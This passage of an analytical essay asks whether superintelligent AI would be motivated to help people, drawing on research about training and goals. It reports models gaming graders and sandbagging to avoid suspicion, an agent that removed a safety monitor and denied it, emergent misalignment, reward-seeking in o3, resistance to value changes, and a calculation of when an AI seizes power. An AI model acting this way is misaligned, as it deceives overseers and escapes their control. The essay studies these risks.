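where *r* is Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, which he put at 170 billion dollars. The same share of that fortune is about 77 dollars, and Arnault doesn't send 77 dollars to every stranger who would like it.

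The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the Sun, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who supposes that the system already has some concern for people. Arnault also has a stronger reason to refuse than the superintelligence does. Giving 77 dollars to all eight billion people would cost him more than 600 billion, over three times his fortune, whereas the superintelligence would have to spare light for only one Earth. Even so, a system with slight concern for people would leave them without sunlight if it always gained more from using that light in another way, as in the earlier example of a system that weighed human welfare against everything else it wanted.

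If Earth did get its sunlight, people would survive, but they would still have malaria. Suleyman's definition of alignment also covers only survival, since he describes it as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. People who protect a forest for its monkeys don't usually treat the monkeys' diseases.

Whether a superintelligence would cure malaria probably depends more on what it cares about than on the resources required. If it already knew a great deal of biology, a cure might take far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun in a day. Even slight concern for what people want would give it a reason to cure those with malaria, because they want to be well. If it cared slightly about the survival of the species instead, it could ignore the disease, which has never come close to wiping out humanity. A system that valued people as an unspoilt part of nature might even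 object to a cure.

### Caring about the wrong thing

A strong concern for people can turn out worse than a weak one if it has the wrong object. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that asks for a set of moral principles and then enforces them throughout the universe. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. The genie can reshape almost anything, and it follows the wording of its instructions with no common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm use it to test goals that designers might give a superintelligence:

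| Goal | What a powerful and literal system might do |
|---|---|
| The most pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best experience |
| The most pleasure for humans | Alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels perfect |
| The least human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| The most satisfied human desires | Alter people's brains so that they only want to lie on the ground |

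The second case relies on research suggesting that pleasure isn't itself a sensation. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, certain brain regions add it to sensations. A system that controlled these regions could add pleasure to any sensation, so it wouldn't need to provide music or good food.

The last case could arise even though people don't want anyone to rewire them. Suppose two sisters each want to live alone in their late mother's house. The system can give the house to only one of them, but if it alters the other so that she wants only to lie on the floor, it satisfies both. A system that counts satisfied desires will therefore prefer the alteration. One person's desires can also conflict, and then no possible world would satisfy them all. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against a system that fulfils people's values by changing them.

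All four cases depend on the genie taking requests literally, which is less plausible now than in 2012, when Muehlhauser and Helm expected designers to write out a system's goals. Today's language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and they can tell that someone who asks to be happier isn't asking for brain surgery. But like the ethics professor who breaks her promises, a system could understand this and still pursue something else. The cases therefore show which goals a caring system must not have, but not whether anyone would build a system with one of those goals.

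People are often wrong about what they want, which is a problem if the system is told to give it to them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and happily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

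Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that designers should aim for what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. A woman who wants cake, but wishes she didn't, would get help giving it up. They admit that this leaves hard questions, including whose wishes to count and whether different people's wishes would agree. This approach also lets the system overrule what people say they want. A doctor allowed to act on what he thinks his patients would want if they were wiser could do much good, but he could also use that permission to do whatever he liked.

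A caring system would also have to know which problems to leave alone. *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts the common objection that a life without obstacles would be miserable. It expresses hope for systems that would end senseless deaths but leave people with real decisions and the chance to make mistakes. One reader replied that cancer research may inspire the people who do it, but no sane person would refuse to press a button that eliminated cancer. This seems right, but most cases are harder. A system that gave both partners in every unhappy marriage perfect advice might settle something they would rather have worked out themselves.

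### A morally good system might not put people first

A morally good system wouldn't necessarily favour humans, even if knowing what is right did move it to act. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes this point in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, with suffering counted as negative. On this view, a given amount of happiness counts equally whether a human, a shrimp or a machine enjoys it.

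Nobody knows whether machines can be happy. Suppose they can, and that a unit of electricity can support either one person or ten digital minds, all equally contented. With 1,000 units, a utilitarian system could support 1,000 people or 10,000 digital minds, so each unit it gave to people would mean nine fewer contented lives. The more efficient the digital minds were, the stronger the utilitarian case would be for giving them all the electricity. Philosophers call such minds utility monsters, because they turn resources into happiness so efficiently that utilitarianism would require giving them everyone else's share.

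Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, who call such beings "super-beneficiaries". He reports that they describe a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, and he says this would leave people in a terrarium. But 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output alone is about 220,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives. People could be far richer than they are today, and the system could cure every disease they have. Hendrycks's stronger point is that nobody could guarantee the compromise. He argues that a utilitarian who had to choose between human survival and a vast number of happy machines should, by their own theory, choose the machines.

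Hendrycks worries most about the people who build AI. He quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent or so because AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and utilitarians at an AI company releasing a system to take control anyway because they think it would govern better. The percentages are one person's estimates, and Hendrycks's other evidence includes marriages and a shared house, which reveal little about what anyone would do. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. But his argument doesn't depend on them, since a system that became a utilitarian by its own reasoning would face the same choice.

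The essay drew replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and Hendrycks calls it utilitarian-aligned. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter objects that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems might be incapable of well-being, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future. Another points out that a utilitarian who wanted to replace people with happy machines would still have to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's happiness.

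These replies show that utilitarians today have good reasons to protect humanity, but those reasons depend on facts that could change. If it became clear that digital minds were happy and that someone knew how to make more of them, much of this case for human control would disappear.

The first commenter also complains that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because it leads to a conclusion people dislike, and points out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting the intuitions of people who benefit from the present arrangement. Hendrycks could answer that slave owners had to give up an unjust privilege, while here people might have to give up their lives. One can also accept impartiality and still deny that it entitles a few employees of AI companies to risk everybody's future.

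Hendrycks would prefer AI systems to follow something closer to common sense. He recommends Eigenism, a theory on which each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are, so a parent may put her own child before a stranger's. A third commenter replies that people often feel closer to others of their own sex or race, so the theory seems to permit favouring them, but notes that Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. Applying the theory to a machine raises a further difficulty, because a superintelligence might be more closely connected to a million copies of itself than to any human being. Eigenism could then lead it to put people last, unless its designers made sure that it counted them as its closest connections.

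Even without digital minds, an impartial system might not start with human problems. People slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year, many after short and painful lives. A system that took this suffering seriously could decide that closing factory farms was more urgent than curing malaria. That decision might be right, and some people would be glad of it, but it would not bring the future promised in the utopian accounts.

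### An offer to end suffering

Suppose a superintelligence discovers how to end all human suffering by altering people's brains. A harmless virus would spread the change to everyone within a month. People would still notice injuries and avoid danger, but nothing would feel bad, and nobody would grieve when a friend died. The idea has some basis in reality, since Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, feels almost no pain and very little anxiety.

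An obedient system would release or destroy the virus, depending on what the people in charge told it to do. If it took instructions from the head of one company, a single person would decide for eight billion. If it took them from each individual, it would need a treatment that didn't spread, so that someone in constant pain could accept it while her neighbour refused. The system would have no view about which of these arrangements was better. People's answers might also depend on how the system described the offer, since they could agree to "an end to suffering" and reject "an end to grief".

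A caring system's actions would depend on what it cared about. If it wanted only to minimise suffering, it would release the virus without asking, or kill everyone if that were quicker. If it cared about what people want, it would ask them, and it would leave a widow alone if she wanted to go on missing her husband. If it cared about what they would want after long reflection, it might predict that she would eventually agree and treat her against her will. Asking her afterwards wouldn't show whether it had been right, because the treatment would have left her unable to feel bad about it.

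A morally good system would do whatever the correct morality required. If total utilitarianism is correct, it would probably release the virus no matter how many people objected, unless the change would make people less happy overall or the resources could do more good elsewhere. If morality forbids altering people without their consent, the system would let those who refused go on suffering. Either way, it would also have to consider farm animals, who suffer too and can't give or refuse consent.

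## How training gives AI systems their goals, and what tests have found

Whether a superintelligence turned out obedient, caring or morally good would depend largely on how people trained it. Developers can choose what a system learns from and which behaviour they reward, though they can't change which moral claims are true or how much a machine would gain from trade.

Developers can't simply write a goal into a modern AI system. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any text. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the model behaves as its developers want in the cases they check. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can yet reliably work out a model's goals by examining them.

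Researchers therefore have to infer goals from tests, which can measure knowledge, behaviour or motive. The ethics professor who breaks her promises would pass a test of moral knowledge and fail a test of behaviour. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector might be watching would pass both. To learn his motive, a tester would have to convince him that no inspector is watching and see whether he still gives correct change.

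### Learning from human text

Pretraining, the first stage, trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. One passage might read "The patient was in pain, so the nurse called a doctor". When the model reaches "nurse", it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave "called" 5 per cent, the training program changes the model's weights so that it would give "called" a slightly higher probability after the same words. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text convincingly.

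This procedure doesn't reward the model for helping anyone. But a model that predicts text about nurses well has learned something about what nurses do and why, and it has also learned to predict what the poisoner does in a detective novel.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks learning from human text gives AI developers an advantage that natural selection lacked. Models need to understand what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at a very early stage, so developers can aim at concepts the model already has. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it couldn't make that their goal, because until recently nobody had the concept. People evolved appetites for food and sex instead. Carlsmith accepts that a system could understand concepts such as honesty without caring about them, but he thinks learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

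Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model entirely new goals. If so, developers could make a model benevolent by bringing out a persona it already knows how to imitate, such as a conscientious doctor, and suppressing harmful ones, such as a poisoner. A model with the doctor's persona might want to cure malaria even if training had never rewarded it for working on malaria, because conscientious doctors want their patients to be well.

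The same inheritance could also produce dangerous systems. Amodei points out that models learn from many science-fiction stories in which AI rebels against humanity, which could shape their expectations about their own behaviour. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. Or it might have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than what the mastermind is trying to achieve. Tests might not reveal such a persona, because models can show different personalities in different circumstances.

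Larger models seem to learn more about human moral opinion. In 2025, Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave about fifty language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car can't stop in time and must hit one of two groups. Among models with public weights, the larger ones tended to make choices closer to those of the human participants. Newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones.

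This is mainly evidence about models' knowledge of human preferences. A model that can predict whom most people would spare might not drive that way, and most people may be wrong. Results on other tasks are less encouraging, since larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones on the *Deep Value Benchmark*.

Mazeika and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring motive in *Utility Engineering*, because they asked models what they preferred rather than what was right. They found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. An agent that wanted to keep its final goals would give answers like the larger models' answers. But the models were only choosing between descriptions of events, and their choices had no effect, so the results don't show whether the models would act on their preferences. Many people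 would say they prefer a world without malaria but never give money for a bed net.

### Learning from rewards

A model that has only been pretrained might respond to a question about malaria with three more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

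Suppose a man describes pains in his chest. The model tells him not to worry in 70 per cent of its answers and to see a doctor in the other 30. The people rating the answers like good news, so they give the reassuring ones 8 points and the others 6. The average score is

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4.

Many training methods make answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. Here the reassuring answers score above average, so the system gives them more often. The developers are therefore training it to flatter people, although they wanted something like a good doctor.

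If the raters were cardiologists who gave 2 points for reassurance and 9 for advice to see a doctor, the same method would make the model more helpful. But its motive would be as uncertain as the motive of the AI that learned to paint a barn red. The training might have made it more concerned about patients, more inclined to follow medical guidelines or more eager to please cardiologists.

Good scores can be misleading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of features of the disease. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another, this works well at those two hospitals but not at a third.

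Flattery is less effective on programs that check answers than on people, but a capable model can still cheat these programs. Højmark and colleagues describe several recent cases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The models' developers presumably wanted them to do the tasks honestly, and both models clearly understood the tasks well enough to know what the checks were for.

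### How narrow training can change general conduct

Rewards and examples can affect behaviour far outside the subject they cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model about other things, including what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice to someone who was bored.

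Amodei's account of personas could explain this. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's software is probably dishonest in general, so the examples may have brought out a dishonest character as well as a bad programmer. Training on the same code didn't have the same effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. This supports the explanation, because the programmer in those examples was helping a teacher, not secretly adding flaws.

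Later in 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the internal activity of affected models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found patterns associated with misaligned personas, including one for a toxic character, and adjusting these patterns made the models' answers better or worse. Training an affected model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored it to normal.

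Betley and colleagues' experiment measures behaviour, mostly answers to questions. Wang and colleagues add some evidence about what causes that behaviour, though a pattern associated with toxic characters isn't necessarily a lasting goal. These results give optimists reason for hope as well as worry. If a few thousand examples of bad code can make a model behave worse on subjects from advice to politics, examples of good conduct in medicine might make it behave well in research that nobody has time to check.

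Ordinary training could cause the same damage by accident. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to cheat their graders also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Developers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. The model may still cheat, but because cheating is allowed, it need not learn to be a rule-breaker. A teacher who can't stop pupils from copying might similarly call the test a group exercise, so that they don't get used to deceiving her. Even with this method, the model can generalise in ways its developers don't want.

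### What developers ask for in writing

Companies also train models on written principles. In one method, the model learns the principles and practises reasoning about them before it answers. In another, a second model compares answers with the principles, and its judgements become the reward. The model might come to want what the principles describe, or it might learn only what a principled answer looks like and give one whenever somebody could be checking.

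OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document setting out the company's principles for its models, told them to consider OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity only when interpreting their rules. They were not to act directly for humanity's benefit unless explicitly told to. They were also to have no goals beyond those their instructions implied, which ruled out preserving themselves, making money for OpenAI and enforcing morality. A model that noticed a promising malaria drug while sorting a laboratory's data would have been allowed to tell the user about it, but not to start a research programme.

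OpenAI explained its reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The company said that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. It also considered whether advanced AI could work out the right behaviour by itself, and answered that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about ethics and values, which fits the orthogonality thesis.

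OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains the five values:

- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
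- Harm minimisation means respecting firm limits and taking account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency mean telling the truth about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency means helping people to make sense of things, reach their own decisions and carry them out.
- Care means considering the situation of the people whom the model's actions affect, keeping to social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

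A system could show care in this sense without having anyone's good as a final goal, just as a surgeon can fulfil her duty of care to a patient she dislikes. This care is still based on a kind of obedience, though to what people mean and not just what they say.

The new version also limits how far a model may go in working out what people mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that when a user might regret a decision, the model may point out things the user has overlooked but must not treat a decision it predicts the user will eventually make as one already made. Under this rule, a system that could end all suffering with a virus would not be allowed to give it to an unwilling widow because it expected her to agree later. The model must also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down.

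Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI downplayed kindness and love of humanity when it removed most of its guidance on style. Love of humanity had its own section in the old version, and he objects that it isn't a style. His complaint is fair if those words helped bring out a benevolent persona, but at least part of the old guidance concerned what a model could say about itself. The 2025 version allowed a model to say that it "loves humanity" while telling it not to pretend to have feelings, and a model could follow that advice perfectly without loving humanity.

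Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue, as Mowshowitz notes. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will care about people and about the good it can do by helping to solve important problems, including disease and poverty. This is close to the motive that the utopian accounts depend on. But the constitution gives higher priority to not undermining human oversight, because training might leave Claude with bad values that neither it nor Anthropic has noticed.

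The two companies are therefore taking different risks. If OpenAI succeeds, its models will work on malaria when someone asks them to, so patients will depend on the people giving the instructions. Claude will have its own reason to help those patients if Anthropic succeeds, but a model that cares about outcomes might be more tempted to overrule people who get in the way. That is one reason the constitution ranks human oversight so highly.

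Neither document is evidence of what a model wants. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that later GPT-5 models complied with the Model Spec in roughly 85 to 90 per cent of its tests. These tests measure behaviour, and a model that complies in a test may not comply elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

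### A maternal instinct

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts" rather than aim for obedience, and he repeated the idea in 2026. He thinks people won't be able to control systems much cleverer than themselves by dominating them. The only example he sees of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and the baby has that control only because she cares about it.

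If a superintelligence cared about everyone as a mother cares about her child, it would try to cure malaria without waiting for instructions. It would also want to keep caring, just as a mother wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent to her child. The motive Hinton proposes could therefore survive a great increase in intelligence.

One objection is that maternal care comes from biology. Evolution favoured it, and hormones such as oxytocin help produce a mother's attachment, but an AI system has no hormones and no young. Hinton could answer that a system needs only to behave as a caring mother would, for whatever reason, and that models are trained on a great deal of writing about mothers. His proposal would then be a suggestion about which persona to select. Developers would still need to make the selection reliable and check that it had worked, and Hinton said in 2025 that he didn't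 know how to do this technically.

Mothers are also a mixed example. They usually put their own children ahead of other people's, so a maternal superintelligence could put the citizens of one country first. They also constantly, and rightly, overrule their babies. A system that treated adults this way might cure their diseases but forbid them to climb mountains. OpenAI's rule against replacing people's decisions with the model's own is meant to prevent this.

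### Wanting to help or wanting the reward

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, devised a test that comes closer to measuring motive. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users or developers want, or what it thinks the grader will reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs to make them conflict.

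The experiment had four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turned the description into thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents.
3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences were swapped.
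4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't just imitate an example. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the task instructions, because when they did state them, some models recognised the test and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

Swapping the preferences also made it clearer which party a model was trying to please. In an early attempt, the documents gave only one party's view. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a particular style of code, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. This made it look as though the model cared about European law. Documents that explicitly describe a disagreement between the two parties avoid this problem because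 the model can't please both.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then applied it to copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning. This training targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

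| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise. A rate of 87 per cent means the late copy broke its promise about 6.7 times for every time it kept it, and a rate of 9 per cent means it did so about 0.1 times. The first figure is about 68 times the second, whereas beliefs about the grader only roughly doubled the odds for the early copy.

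The late copy broke its promise almost as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It became mostly honest only after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

The researchers found a similar trend in 14 sets of coding tasks, where the parties disagreed about harmless matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, its choices changed much less. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat was also far more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original. Swapping those preferences changed its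 behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

Højmark and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Pleasing the grader works in almost every training task, while a strategy such as writing thorough tests works only in some. More reinforcement learning therefore gives a model more chances to learn that thinking about the grader is useful. The copies of o3 sometimes wrote openly about pleasing the grader. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after seeing data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

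This is better evidence about motive than a high score on a behavioural test, because the researchers changed one of the model's beliefs and its behaviour changed to match. But it doesn't establish what the model ultimately wants. A system might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward to keep developers from changing some other goal, and the test can't distinguish the two. The results also come mostly from programming, where models get a lot of reward-based training. Companies add safety training before they release a model, so a copy of o3 from late in training that lacks it isn't the product people used.

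A reward-seeking superintelligence might still cure diseases. If people could quickly check whether patients recovered, and rewarded the system only for recoveries, it would have a good reason to find a cure. But clinical trials take years, and a drug that looked effective in the first few months could earn the reward sooner. The less people understood the system's work, the more its rewards would depend on how good the work looked. If the system became powerful enough, it might seize control of the rewards, and then it would no longer need to cure anyone to get them.

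Safety training won't necessarily remove the goal of getting high scores. A model with this goal will behave well wherever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, so it will get the same scores as a model whose goal is to help. Developers who punish it for a particular deception may teach it only that the grader penalises that deception. They have made some progress on looking inside the model instead. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model hadn't written anything about it. These signs don't show that high scores are the model's only goal.

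### Whether strange motives could be safe enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think training will fail much more thoroughly than this. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current methods produce many strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but now they drink diet cola, whose sweeteners supply almost none. A superintelligence's drives could be just as far from what its developers intended, and it would have the power to remake the world to satisfy them.

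Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, is less sure that the drives will be so strange. Fairly simple training has produced systems that usually behave well, including in situations somewhat unlike their training. He complains that people who worry about AI often count each incident of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He also thinks that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or preserving their harmlessness. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model did either to pursue a truly alien goal.

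But he thinks it quite plausible that future systems will have strange motives, and most of his essay is about what would follow. He accepts that an enormously powerful system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals could create a world containing almost nothing people value. He denies that developers need to build such a system. He thinks they should aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue", and he counts resisting shutdown, as well as seizing power, as going rogue.

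Programs that recognise cats in photographs don't see as people do, and changes to an image that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI system's reasons for refusing to seize power wouldn't have to resemble a person's, as long as it refused in every situation it actually met.

Carlsmith identifies four things that determine whether a system will go rogue: how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how much it wants what it could get with power, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the methods required. Suppose a system values its best permitted option at 60, success in seizing power at 100 and failure at 0. With a 50 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 50, so the system keeps following instructions. If it becomes more capable and its chance rises to 90 per cent, an attempt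 is worth 90, so it will try. But if its aversion to the methods subtracts 40, the attempt is worth only 50, and it will keep following instructions.

The example shows why he relies so much on the aversion. Fear of failure stops protecting people once failure becomes unlikely, and it is hard to make a system so satisfied that it could want nothing more. An aversion to the methods can keep working however capable the system becomes. It is also easier for developers to achieve than complete benevolence, because it doesn't require a correct view of what the future should be like.

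But an aversion protects people only if it covers every method the system could use. The system might be strongly averse to attacking people but only slightly averse to misleading a government into handing over control of its power stations. If that slight aversion takes 5 off the attempt's value, and the chance of success is still 90 per cent, the attempt is worth 85. The system will choose it over the permitted option, even though its aversion to violence hasn't weakened. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy problem. He also acknowledges that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that developers may have to get things right the first time a mistake could be disastrous.

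Yudkowsky and Soares agree that building a system that accepts correction would be a better first goal than building one trusted to run the world. They think this will fail too, because almost any agent has reasons to keep its goals and gain power, and accepting correction goes against those reasons. The objection is strongest for a system that judges every action by its long-term results, and weaker for one that rejects certain actions outright. An honest accountant asked to falsify a company's books, for example, might refuse without first calculating what would happen to the company. Developers would have to preserve that kind of refusal in a system that could plan medical research over many years.

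Carlsmith hopes to use systems of intermediate ability to help with alignment research before much more powerful ones arrive. He thinks this could work if they follow instructions about as reliably as current models do. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to trust that smarter-than-human systems with strange drives will reject opportunities for power, and wants people to move quickly to something safer. His plan also leaves the choice of problems to people. Such a system would look for a malaria cure because someone had asked for one, and its aversion to going rogue would give it no reason to look for one unasked.

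The experiments on o3 make his evidence from good behaviour harder to interpret. Under supervision, a system that refuses to seize power because it rejects the methods will behave much like one that refuses because it expects a grader to punish it. The second system would lose its reason to refuse once it had enough power to ignore the grader.

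## Why the motive is left unexplained

Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a lasting wish to help people, or how to check that it has one. Most of the best-known optimistic forecasts still deal with the problem in a sentence or two. The forecasters may set it aside on purpose. They and their readers may also expect an intelligent machine to be good, and so not notice that the forecast needs the separate premise that the machine will want to help.

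### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies that tested this expectation with a total of 3,895 participants in Britain. The researchers preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their predictions and main analyses in advance so they couldn't choose them later to suit the results.

In the first of four pilot studies, participants read what experts supposedly thought about the future of AI. Some read that AI would probably become far more intelligent than any human, and others that it could never become smart in the way people are. Neither text mentioned what AI would want. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the morality of future AI 3.20 on average, and the second group rated it 2.57.

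The second pilot described a fictional system called OmegaAI, which identified a promising vaccine within minutes in one version and produced nonsense in the other. Participants thought the successful version was more moral, but they may have been giving it credit for the vaccine. Myers and Everett therefore described intelligence more generally in the later studies.

In the other two pilots, participants rated OmegaAI twice. Between the ratings, they read that a breakthrough in machine learning had made OmegaAI either far more intelligent or far more moral. One pilot presented OmegaAI as a system like ChatGPT and the other as an autonomous agent. In both, participants rated it as more moral after reading that its intelligence had increased.

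The five main studies compared OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, participants read that experts had rated one of them extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. In Study 1b, OmegaAI or Tom started out low in one of these qualities, and then a breakthrough (in Tom's case, a pill) raised it. Participants expected greater intelligence to go with greater morality in both OmegaAI and Tom.

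They might have meant only that a clever machine knows more about morality, as the ethics professor who breaks her promises does. Studies 2a and 2b therefore asked separately about two things:

- Moral competence is knowing people's moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and being able to justify them.
- Moral motivation is concern about avoiding harm, wanting to help others, and caring about fairness.

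Myers and Everett also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants still expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to have more moral motivation, although the effect on competence was larger. In Study 3, the researchers asked directly how a breakthrough in intelligence would change competence and moral motivation, and participants said both would increase.

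The table shows how greater intelligence affected ratings of the AI, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference divided by how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Where participants rated the AI twice or estimated a change, the calculation uses the variation in the changes, so those figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

| Study | What participants read about | Morality | Trust | Danger |
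|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Optimistic or pessimistic experts | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B | Success or failure with a vaccine | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C | Breakthrough in a system like ChatGPT | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | Breakthrough in an autonomous agent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
| 1a | High or low intelligence | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| 1b | Breakthrough in intelligence | +0.78 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
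| 2a | High or low skill at achieving goals | +0.89 (motivation) | +1.32 | −0.08 |
| 2b | Breakthrough in that skill | +1.07 (motivation) | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| 3 | The change a breakthrough would cause | +0.92 (motivation) | +0.78 | +0.46 |

In four of the studies, people thought the more intelligent AI was more dangerous. Perceived danger decreased in only two studies, and the evidence was weak in both. Myers and Everett suggest that greater intelligence makes an AI seem more able to do harm but less inclined to. In Study 3, participants who expected a larger increase in the AI's moral motivation tended to expect less danger.

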